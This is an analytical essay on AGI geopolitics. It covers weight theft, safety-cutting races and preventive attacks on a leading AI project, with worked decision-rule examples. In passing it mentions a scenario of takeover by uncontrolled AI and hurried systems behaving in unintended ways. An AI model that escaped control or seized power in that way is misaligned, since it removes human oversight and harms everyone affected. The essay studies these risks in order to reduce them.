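# Why states outside a leading AI project might steal from it, race it or attack it

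## Why outside states might fear a leading AI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several American developers openly aim to build systems that outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes. The leading project is whichever company, state or coalition is closest to building AGI, and an outside state is one with no share in control of that project. The United States currently leads, with models about seven months ahead of China's according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). If AGI arrived on current trends, most governments would therefore be outsiders.

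An outside government could worry about AGI for ordinary reasons, such as lost exports or a weaker army, but the fear most relevant to theft, racing and attack is that the leading project will end up governing everyone. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain the reasoning in *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought. They think an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI doing the work of improving AI) is fairly likely, and that a large enough one could turn the first project to build AGI into a world government without anyone having planned it. They do not predict this outcome, and they list others that could follow the first AGI, including bottlenecks that let competitors catch up, a takeover by AI that nobody controls, and an enlightened global response.

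### How a lead could turn into world government

The argument starts with whom the AI obeys. Developers write a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how their AI should behave. Someone has to decide what goes into it, how to interpret unclear cases and when to change it, and the most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say. The board would then control the AGI and, through it, the more advanced systems that the AGI helps to build. This assumes that developers can get the AGI to follow instructions. A commenter on Forethought's note at the web forum LessWrong expects AGI to end in AI takeover whether or not it starts out obedient. In that case, an outside state would still lose its self-government, but to an AI instead of a board.

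In this scenario, an intelligence explosion quickly takes AI from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and for a time only one project has it. That project holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other actor. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds to this definition that the holder could sustain its position indefinitely. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and use sabotage, persuasion or force to keep anyone else from building superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that this is speculative.

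At that point the project decides what happens to everyone else. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which anyone who copies them can run with enough computing power) or by giving them to political leaders, but that would be its own choice. In that sense it would be a de facto world government, able to impose its decisions on all states whether or not any treaty gives it that role.

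This argument depends almost entirely on its middle step, the claim that a project could dominate everyone. If it could, it would almost by definition decide their fate. Scholars dispute whether AGI would bring that kind of dominance, not least because a nuclear-armed state could retaliate. But states can fear dominance without being certain that it would happen. *Demonstrating Restraint* stresses how many demanding technical conditions a project would have to meet before it could disregard retaliation, yet still allows that foreign governments might be extremely concerned. A government that sees even a modest chance of permanently losing its sovereignty has a reason to act before it knows whether the project could dominate it.

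MacAskill and Hadshar say the outcome depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the explosion. Fast progress leaves others little time to respond, and sustained progress puts the leader's AI further ahead of its rivals'. Concentration is how far the explosion can go without help from third parties. For example, foreign suppliers can stop a project that must keep buying their chips. Nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an explosion would be, and MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the evidence cannot rule out one that is highly so in all three respects. That is enough reason to take the scenario seriously, but it does not make the scenario probable.

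How much outside states have to fear also depends on who runs the project. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over or threaten to. A government-led project has no such authority above it. Other countries would have to restrain it themselves, using credible threats of war or of cutting off chip-making components to obtain access to the weights. A project led by a coalition would be even harder for them to restrain. A reader of the same note on the Effective Altruism Forum, MacAskill and Hadshar's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), doubts that even democratic institutions would hold, since they have never been tested in a situation where officials could seize so much power so fast. Foreign governments would have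 at least as much reason to doubt it. When a state takes over its leading company, it removes the domestic check on the project, and other countries then face a government that has both the AI and an army.

Forethought presents the note as work in progress, from a line of research it does not currently plan to pursue. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) attaches the same warning to most of the companion papers. The note's policy conclusions are tentative. It argues only that certain arrangements look better than they otherwise would if the world-government scenario is taken seriously, and does not recommend them outright.

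In a single sentence about outside states, MacAskill and Hadshar write that the prospect of world government makes countries outside the project more likely to take drastic action to prevent it. They name the theft of model weights, shortcuts on safety, and kinetic strikes (attacks with physical weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs), but offer no cases in support. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) come closer to giving a reason in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a literature review for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. They write that some states without AGI would see an existential threat because nothing would guarantee that the AGI powers would respect their core interests or their political and physical integrity.

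Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it grows stronger. The leader may sincerely promise to leave others alone, but it has no way to bind itself later, so outsiders lack a credible assurance that it will keep the promise after it becomes dominant. Forethought therefore advises offering outsiders major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

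### What theft, haste and attack would achieve

An outsider that stole the weights would draw level with the leader on the day of the theft, without doing the years of research behind the model. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if a project cannot keep out very well-resourced thieves, competitors with the skill to use and improve the model may always catch up this way. They also need the chips to run it, and they stay level only as long as they can match the leader's next advance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points to AI 2027, a fictional forecast in which a foreign power obtains the weights of a model called Agent-2 and a sprint to copy and scale the system follows. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a weaker substitute for stealing weights that transfers some of the other model's abilities.

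A state with its own programme can speed it up by taking safety shortcuts. Negele and colleagues expect that developers in a hurry may relax safeguards and compress testing and evaluation. Saving two or three months on testing would be a substantial gain against a gap of about seven months. But the hurried system would be more likely to behave in ways its makers did not intend, and other countries would bear that risk too.

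An attack would delay the leading project but give the outsider no AI, so it is worthwhile only if the outsider can use the time to catch up or bargain. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack targets a rival that is about to strike. Preventive attacks could range from cyberattacks on data centres to missile strikes and, at the extreme, full war, which Negele and colleagues describe as a historically rare choice. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and to prevent it by force.

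Stealing from a leading AI project, racing it and attacking it can partly substitute for one another. A government that has a working copy of the leader's model has less reason to bomb the data centre it came from. A leader that makes theft impossible may therefore leave a frightened rival with fewer alternatives to an attack.

### What different outside states could do

China is the clearest case of a nuclear-armed rival with its own frontier laboratories, and it could steal from a leading project, race it or attack it. Its engineers could use stolen weights, and it has its own programme to speed up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that it would attack: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over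 activity that looks harmless. They add that a government might nonetheless risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. They also warn that an AI race could help tip a crisis into war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* gives more weight to the same trigger. It predicts a violent strike on the leader's programme and a highly destructive war if a superpower that has fallen behind can see that time is against it. This prediction relies heavily on the premise that access to AI capability overwhelmingly determines who prevails, and it applies only where the leader's progress is predictable or easy to observe. Both accounts depend on the rival having a clear signal of how far the leader has got.

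States that control parts of the chip supply chain can put pressure on a leading AI project without violence. Negele and colleagues describe how concentrated that supply chain is. The Dutch firm ASML, with optics from Germany's Zeiss, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the most advanced processors, and South Korea leads in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill lists what such countries could threaten to do if the United States pursued AGI alone. They could refuse to supply chips or lithography machines, or supply China instead. They could also bar their citizens from working on American projects, close their markets to American AI, or start an "Airbus for AGI" and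 threaten to cut corners with it. Some countries, he adds, could threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. He concedes that much of this is far from present politics, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. He also notes that a threat need not be very credible when the demand is small.

Europe's leverage through ASML is limited, because ASML depends on an American laser division and is exposed to American export controls, and Europe relies on the United States for security, cloud services and energy. Negele and colleagues therefore see something close to mutual deterrence between the two. The Dutch ban on exporting the most advanced machines to China is an ambiguous precedent, since it slowed Chinese chip-making but the Dutch government imposed it under American pressure. Refusing to sell new machines would not affect the chips already in the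 leader's data centres, so it would work best long before an intelligence explosion and poorly in the middle of one. In a newsletter post on these countries, Forethought also says that their leverage shrinks as the leader pulls ahead, and suggests that they demand kill switches on American data centres while they still can.

Most states have neither frontier laboratories nor control over the chip supply. Some could still attempt espionage or a cyberattack, but a stolen model is of little use without the computing power to run it, and a physical attack on a superpower would invite ruinous retaliation. Their realistic choice is to attach themselves to one of the leaders. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager" and argues that even if the patron wins the race and keeps control of its AI, the client has no recourse if the patron later violates its sovereignty.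 *Plausible Tomorrow 3*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, sketches a future in which the rest of the world trades sovereignty for access to American or Chinese systems. Some clients can get better terms. According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI, and had capital and energy to bargain with.

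This grouping of states is rough. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal but is far from the AI frontier, while Britain and France have nuclear weapons and some standing in AI. Nuclear weapons give such states a last defence against conquest, and Forethought advises middle powers to keep theirs, but they are poorly suited to influencing how another country trains its models.

### Why a coalition has fewer but more frightened outsiders

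A coalition turns some outsiders into members. Forethought names the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as likely participants, so most of the countries that could have withheld equipment would then share control of the project and have a reason to keep supplying it. The project would also have more hard power and fewer potential adversaries. Forethought suggests that a coalition could include the whole chip supply chain, but its plan leaves Taiwan, a large part of that chain on TSMC's figures, out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

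The same features are alarming to states that remain outside. A bigger pool of money, talent and chips could mean a longer lead, and suppliers that an outsider might have courted are now part of the project. Under Forethought's plan, countries that refuse to stop training frontier models would also lose all AI-related trade with the project. The plan encourages China to join, though not as a founder. MacAskill lists as a drawback of a democratic coalition that China is less likely to take part than in a project under the United Nations, "which could lead to racing or conflict". China is thus both the state most likely to stay out and the one with the widest choice of responses. It might even find theft easier, since more participants make secrets harder to guard.

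The checks that coalition members place on one another offer limited reassurance to a state outside the coalition. Forethought illustrates these checks with a calculation. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian ambitions, and four leaders would have to conspire to make the project autocratic, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This figure is right only if the leaders' ambitions are independent, which they may not be among allied politicians facing the same crisis. It also covers only the risk that the coalition becomes a tyranny. Beijing or Moscow would have more reason to worry that the coalition could dominate the countries it left out even if all its members remained democracies.

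## What the theory of preventive war predicts

The idea of a commitment problem is older than the debate about AI. The political scientist James Fearon gave it its standard form in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). Wars destroy lives and wealth, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should both do better by agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Fearon looked for reasons rational governments might fight anyway. One is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Another is the commitment problem.

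A simplified version of Fearon's model, with invented numbers, shows how a coming shift in power can cause a war even if neither state is bluffing. Two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a war in the first period would take everything in both. The declining state would win that war with probability 0.8, but fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.3. By the second period, its chance of winning a war will have fallen to 0.1. If it fights at once, its expected payoff is 2 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most 1 in the first period, even if the rising state concedes everything, and only about 0.1 in the second. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.1, so the declining state attacks even when the rising state offers everything it currently can.

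Both would do better under a different deal. If the declining state received 0.7 in each period, it would get 1.4 in total and the rising state would get 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 (minus its own costs) it could expect from war. But the declining state knows in advance that the rising state could take nearly everything by force in the second period, and so would have no reason to keep giving it 0.7. In a race to AGI, the leading project is in the position of the rising state, and everyone outside it is in the position of the declining state. A promise to respect the outsiders' sovereignty once the project has won is like the promise of 0.7 in the second period.

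Robert Powell argued in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that several of Fearon's cases share a large, rapid shift in power. Speed matters because a rising state can concede only so much in any one period. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only to 0.5 in the example above, waiting could be worth as much as 1.5 to the declining state, and the two could reach a deal. An intelligence explosion might leave time for hardly any of the many small concessions that a power shift spread over decades allows.

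Experts disagree about how fast AI would shift power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Miles Brundage expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Karl Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s. Mueller also assumes that economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it. On his timetable the commitment problem would be milder, because the leader could make and keep a series of smaller bargains along the way.

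### Why visibility matters

In Fearon's and Powell's models, power shifts by itself, as it might when one country's population grows faster than another's. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in "Known Unknowns" (2014), treat the shift as the result of a decision to arm. A government considering a powerful new weapon has to allow for the chance that its rival may attack before the weapon is ready. The threat of attack is credible only if the rival would lose more from the shift in power than from a war. When the threat is credible and the rival can see the programme clearly, the government does better not to start. When the weapon would make little difference to the balance of power, the government builds it and the rival accepts it.

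War becomes a real danger when the weapon would make a large difference but the programme is hard to detect. The government may then risk building the weapon in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion, even if no programme exists. Debs and Monteiro interpret the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 this way.

A leading AI project is only partly visible to outsiders. Brundage points out that they can make informed estimates of a country's computing power, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. It is much harder to tell who controls the computing power, what they are using it for, and which algorithmic discoveries they have made. A government could therefore know that a rival had built an enormous data centre without knowing whether the AI inside was answering customers' questions or designing its own successor. On Debs and Monteiro's account,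 this uncertainty makes preventive war more likely if AGI would transform the balance of power.

Unlike a weapons programme, AI is also something companies build to make money. A threat of attack might persuade a government to give up a secret bomb, but with AI it would have to persuade the government to give up a profitable industry. MAIM, the deterrence scheme that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose, therefore works only if outsiders can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business.

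Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think outsiders could verify an agreement to limit a superintelligence project. They expect such a project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and states have verified arms agreements under those conditions in the past. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to Kreps and colleagues, argue instead that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into both military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's description fits the present industry better, since the firms that aim at superintelligence also sell their models to the public. A secretive government project might be closer to what Katzke and Futerman expect.

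Sarah Kreps argues that the long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, is more dangerous than AGI itself, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Debs and Monteiro's model supports her on transparency. Her claim about speed is more doubtful, because a faster race also shifts power more quickly, and in Powell's analysis this makes a peaceful bargain harder.

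### A rule for when an outsider gains by acting

These models describe how two governments bargain. A single outside government deciding whether to steal or attack can use a simpler rule. Let π be the chance that the leading project comes to dominate if the outsider does nothing. Let K be what the future is worth to the outsider if nobody dominates, and L what it is worth if the leading project does. Let C be what the outsider loses by acting, and s the probability that acting prevents domination that would otherwise have happened.

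If the outsider does nothing, its expected future is worth (1 − π)K + πL, which equals K − π(K − L). If it acts, the chance of domination falls from π to π(1 − s), so its future is worth K − π(1 − s)(K − L) − C. Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that the outsider gains by acting if

s × π × (K − L) > C.

The action is worth taking only if the harm from domination, multiplied by the chance that domination is coming and by the chance that the action would stop it, is greater than the losses from the action.

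These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the outsider values a world without domination at 100 and a dominated one at 10, and the chance of domination is 0.3. Doing nothing is then worth 73. Stealing the leader's model weights has a 0.3 chance of preventing domination, so it brings an average gain of 0.3 × 0.3 × 90 = 8.1, against a loss of 2, mostly from spies' salaries and diplomatic embarrassment. A strike on the leader's data centres has a 0.5 chance of preventing domination, so it brings an average gain of 13.5, against a loss of 40 from the retaliation that would follow.

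Theft is clearly worthwhile on these figures and a strike is clearly not. Even a strike that was certain to work would gain only 27. The results change as the outsider becomes more convinced that domination is coming:

| Chance of domination (π) | Gain from theft | Theft after cost of 2 | Gain from strike | Strike after cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 4.5 | −35.5 |
| 0.30 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 13.5 | −26.5 |
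| 0.60 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 27.0 | −13.0 |
| 0.95 | 25.7 | 23.7 | 42.8 | 2.8 |

An outsider gains from theft once π is above about 0.07, but from a strike only once π is above about 0.89. It would have to be nearly certain of being dominated before it attacked, but would send spies on a mild suspicion. This is one reason to expect a good deal of espionage and very few strikes.

The same figures show how theft can substitute for attack. At π = 0.95, an outsider whose only option is to strike gains slightly from striking. If it can try theft first, and a failed attempt leaves it no worse off, the chance of domination falls from 0.95 to 0.665. A strike would then gain about 30, which no longer covers its cost. In this extreme case, making the leader's weights impossible to steal could therefore lead the outsider to attack instead. At π = 0.3, better security has no such effect, because striking is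 a bad choice whether or not theft is possible. Better security is therefore dangerous only when the outsider is already very afraid of domination and has a strike that might work.

Mueller classifies the ways of averting an attack, and each changes a different part of the rule. Hardening or hiding facilities lowers s. Threatening retaliation raises C. Reassurances and rewards raise L by improving the future the outsider expects under a dominant leader, and may also reduce its estimate of π. A country can also improve its own prospects, and a government that expects to survive someone else's AGI has less reason to prevent it by force. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing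 to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons.

The rule treats the loss from retaliation as one known number, but in practice retaliation would come in stages. The attacker might lose 10 in a limited response, or 310 if the conflict escalates to nuclear war. If the chance of escalation is 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 310 = 40, as in the example. If the attacker believes it can keep that chance down to 1%, the expected loss falls to 13, just below the gain of 13.5, and the strike looks worthwhile at π = 0.3. So the decision can depend on how confident a government is that it can control escalation, and governments are poor at judging this.

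The other quantities are also guesses. An outsider's estimate of π may be wildly wrong, because no project has ever achieved this kind of dominance. The outsider may also be able to wait until it knows more. But waiting is risky, because the leader may use the time to protect its facilities, and a strike after the decisive breakthrough may be useless.

There are also many outsiders. A successful strike would protect all of them, while the attacker would suffer most of the retaliation, so each government has a reason to let another one attack. However, one government is enough to start a war. If ten governments capable of attacking each had an independent 5% chance of badly overestimating the threat, the chance that at least one did so would be about 40%. Theft by one outsider would not necessarily reassure the rest, who might then face two potential rulers instead of one.

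Finally, the rule leaves out dangers that the leader and the outsider share. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a game-theoretic model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### How likely a preventive attack is

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* approaches the same problem without assigning numbers. Its English abstract describes a typology of how the United States or China might respond if its competitor seemed poised to win the race to AGI. The typology concentrates on preventive actions to undermine the competitor's AI programme, and draws on past shifts in power and on nuclear proliferation. It also covers a state that has already developed AGI and then faces a challenge to its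 lead. According to the abstract, uncertainty about AGI could put leaders under strong pressure to act while they still can, or make them unwilling to take great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues describes many forms of preventive action. The targets might be laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power plants, the models themselves, or people such as researchers and investors. An attacker could use missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination, coercive threats or psychological warfare. Some of these would harm the attacker much less than the strike in the example above, especially if the victim could not prove who was responsible. A state might choose a covert attack that delayed the leader by a few months even if π were far below 0.89, although a short delay would be less likely to prevent domination.

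Mueller adds that China's leaders might not want to stop American progress. They might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting China to put it to better use. An attack would then be counterproductive, and espionage would be a priority. They might also doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by a private laboratory. In terms of the rule, such a government sees a low chance of being dominated and an easy way to share in the leader's success.

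The most direct assessment is a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI, assuming rapid technical progress and examining its political effects. From three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop someone else from getting one. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions.

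This is a reasoned judgement about scenarios without close precedent, and "low" could mean anything from a negligible chance to one that would be alarming in a war between nuclear powers. The comparison between the two kinds of war is more informative, and the decision rule may explain it. A state that already has AGI no longer has to guess whether the technology works, and it may have better weapons than its challenger. If those weapons raised the chance of success to 0.8 and cut the cost of attacking to 15, an attack would be worthwhile if the state saw at least about a 21% chance that the challenger would otherwise come to dominate it, compared with about 89% for the outsider's strike in the earlier example.

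If Burdette and Demelash are right, an outside state has to worry both that the leader will eventually govern it and that the leader may attack it when it is about to catch up. The risk of attack makes both theft and racing more dangerous, because either could bring the outsider close enough for the leader to feel threatened. It also makes the leader's promises more important, since an outsider that expected to be attacked for catching up would have less to lose by attacking first.

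Leaders' beliefs are central to the study's account of when preventive attack is likely. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarises the study's answer to whether the race will make war more likely as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI". The size of the coming power shift influences a government only through what its leaders expect. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could act quite differently if one of them dismissed superintelligence as marketing.

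### The case for expecting war, and the doubts

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual case for racing to superintelligence implies that racing is extremely dangerous. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions, but point out that if they are true, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence and might risk war to stop it.

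They allow three exceptions in which a state could race without much risk of war: its adversaries do not realise how important superintelligence is, it can keep its project secret, or its adversaries believe they can win the race themselves. The first exception contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the required scale. And if adversaries expect to win, the race is close, so the state cannot count on victory.

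This last reply works against an advocate of racing who holds all the assumptions together, but real governments may not all share those assumptions. American leaders might be convinced that superintelligence is coming while Chinese leaders dismiss it. Rendall and colleagues have this kind of disbelief in mind when they doubt that a preventive war would happen. They also see a drawback in it, because a government that ignores superintelligence will also ignore the danger of losing control of it. A leading project cannot rely on this disbelief, which is likely to fade as the project's AI visibly improves and may disappear just when the project is closest to a decisive lead.

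Rendall and colleagues' second doubt is whether an attack would work. They say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and that there may be no feasible way to do so. A lower s makes every form of attack less attractive. However, a long enough delay would serve an outsider's purpose, even if the programme were not permanently destroyed.

Nuclear retaliation is the most serious obstacle. Katzke and Futerman accept that provoking a full nuclear response would be as bad for the attacker as letting the leader finish. But they argue that an adversary might think it could keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They expect non-nuclear attacks to be more tempting because these seem less likely to bring massive retaliation. Similarly, in the staged example, a strike became worthwhile once the attacker believed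 the chance of escalation was 1% instead of 10%.

Rendall and colleagues' comparison with the Cuban missile crisis is less direct than it looks. President Kennedy accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strike some advisers wanted, and the crisis ended in a bargain that included the withdrawal of American missiles from Turkey. The crisis shows that a government may run nuclear risks to prevent a shift in power, but also that it will look hard for something short of an attack. An outside state in the same position might begin with an ultimatum or a restriction on chip supplies.

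The two papers disagree less than they first appear to. Katzke and Futerman describe what rational governments would do if they knew that superintelligence would be decisive, while Rendall and colleagues say that actual governments may not believe this or may lack a good way to act on it. Both papers regard a race as dangerous and recommend cooperation. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever the other did.

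Rendall and colleagues also describe how an AI race could cause a war that nobody intended as preventive. Both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and one side may have secretly compromised the other's military networks. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, in which each side knows things its opponent does not. Neither the commitment problem nor the decision rule covers it, so an estimate of the chance of preventive attack understates the total chance that an AI race leads to war.

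### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect outsiders

Fearon himself thinks much of this fear is mistaken. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is unlikely to let anyone conquer a nuclear-armed state. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. If economic size no longer decides whether a nuclear state can defend itself, an AI-driven boom would not enable the leading project to conquer one.

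AGI would overturn this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. Fearon considers both unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, communications cut off from outside networks, or random movements that no amount of intelligence can predict. A perfect missile shield would face even worse engineering problems, and it would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

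Fearon's argument implies that China and Russia should have a low estimate of π, because their nuclear weapons would give them a strong last defence. If π fell to 0.05 in the earlier example, a strike would gain only 2.25 and cost 40. Even theft would not be worthwhile as a way to prevent domination, though it might still be profitable. Countries without nuclear weapons lack this defence. Fearon accepts that AGI could make armies more effective against them, and they would depend on an ally's protection or the leader's goodwill.

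Fearon's argument is also mainly about conquest. Elsewhere, Mueller has listed the powers that AGI enthusiasts expect the technology to provide, which include irresistible military and cyber attack and invulnerability to nuclear weapons, but also explosive economic growth and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A government that was losing its markets or its hold on public opinion could hardly answer every loss with missiles. Fearon answers that a state coerced over truly vital interests can threaten to use nuclear weapons, and that it is fanciful to imagine AI persuading huge majorities of whatever its owner wished. He concedes that a state would have no good response to AI that could brainwash or extort its leaders. His argument is therefore stronger for invasion than for a slow loss of independence.

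Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a capability that people cannot yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not identify a way to defeat a dispersed nuclear arsenal. Fearon also relies on threatened states to respond with countermeasures, and accepts that how quickly they do so would depend on political and organisational circumstances. A more specific worry is that these countermeasures might come too late, since new submarines take years to build and an intelligence explosion might take months.

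If Fearon is right, the military premise of Katzke and Futerman's argument is false, because they define a decisive advantage as one that undermines nuclear deterrence. States would then have no reason to fear that the leader could disarm them, or to race for the ability to disarm others.

### Why a false belief can be enough

An outside government acts on what it believes, so it may attack because it overestimates the threat. Suppose the true chance of domination is 0.02, perhaps because nuclear deterrence would hold, but the government's leaders put it at 0.95. With the earlier figures, they would attack because they think a strike gains them 42.8 and loses them 40, when it really gains them only 0.9. Mueller argues that expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is actually approaching. Brundage similarly warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if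 it believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

Such a belief can be reasonable. A cautious defence ministry plans for the worst, and it cannot check whether the leader's AI has found a way to track the country's submarines. The leader may be unable to prove that it hasn't, or unwilling to reveal the information needed to prove it. Katzke and Futerman add that prominent Americans have given Beijing and Moscow reasons for concern by saying openly that they hope to use AI to gain lasting military superiority. Such statements frighten outsiders whether or not that superiority is achievable.

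Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike would remain unlikely even if AI made one more likely to succeed, because no leader could be confident it would work. He is more worried about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. States might also protect their arsenals in dangerous ways, for instance by programming missiles before launch so that nobody could redirect them afterwards. In either case, a mistaken belief in AI dominance could raise the risk of nuclear war without any attack on an AI project.

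False beliefs can also prevent a war, because leaders who underestimate AI have no reason to attack a project they consider harmless, even if it is about to overtake them. Import AI describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI could become, they may make a preventive attack more likely, but if they say little, they are hoping that powerful AI will be stabilising when it arrives. Even if they say little, the leading project's advances may convince foreign governments of AI's power when little time remains to negotiate.

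## What formal models say about racing and safety shortcuts

A government that fears domination but has no good way to steal from the leading project or attack it can still try to catch up by taking safety shortcuts. Other countries would share the risk, because a disaster with highly capable AI would not be confined to one country. Since at least 2013, researchers have built mathematical models of races in which competitors give up some safety for a better chance of winning.

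### How fear of domination makes a risk of disaster acceptable

In the running example, the outsider values a future without domination at 100 and a dominated one at 10. It sees a 0.3 chance of domination, so waiting is worth 73. If a safety shortcut cut that chance to 0.2, the outsider's future would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, before counting any risk of disaster. If the shortcut also adds a probability r of losing everything, an outcome valued at 0, that future is worth (1 − r) × 82. This is more than 73 as long as r is below 9/82, or about 11%. A government with no fear of domination would gain nothing from the same shortcut, so it should refuse even a 1% risk.

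The limit depends on how likely domination is and how bad it would be. In each row below, the shortcut lowers the chance of domination by 0.1:

| Chance of domination | Value of a dominated future | Waiting | Shortcut before disaster risk | Highest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, cut to 0.2 | 10 | 73 | 82 | 11% |
| 0.3, cut to 0.2 | 60 | 88 | 92 | 4% |
| 0.95, cut to 0.85 | 10 | 14.5 | 23.5 | 38% |
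| 0.95, cut to 0.85 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 6% |

An outsider that is nearly sure of harsh domination would accept up to a 38% risk of losing everything, because it has little left to lose. If it expected better treatment, it would accept less risk, because the shortcut would prevent a smaller harm and a disaster would destroy more. These limits assign disaster a value of zero. A government that valued it at −100 would accept an added risk of only about 5% in the first case.

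The outsider's limit leaves out the harm to everyone else. A neutral country that valued the future at 90 whoever won would lose 9.9 on average from an 11% risk and gain nothing. The outsider's own gain may not last. If the leader also hurried and the chance of domination returned to 0.3, a shortcut with a 10% risk would leave the outsider with 0.9 × 73 = 65.7, less than the 73 it had before, even without counting the danger from the leader's haste.

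### Enmity, extra teams and knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a mediocre team can win by skimping on precautions when μ is small.

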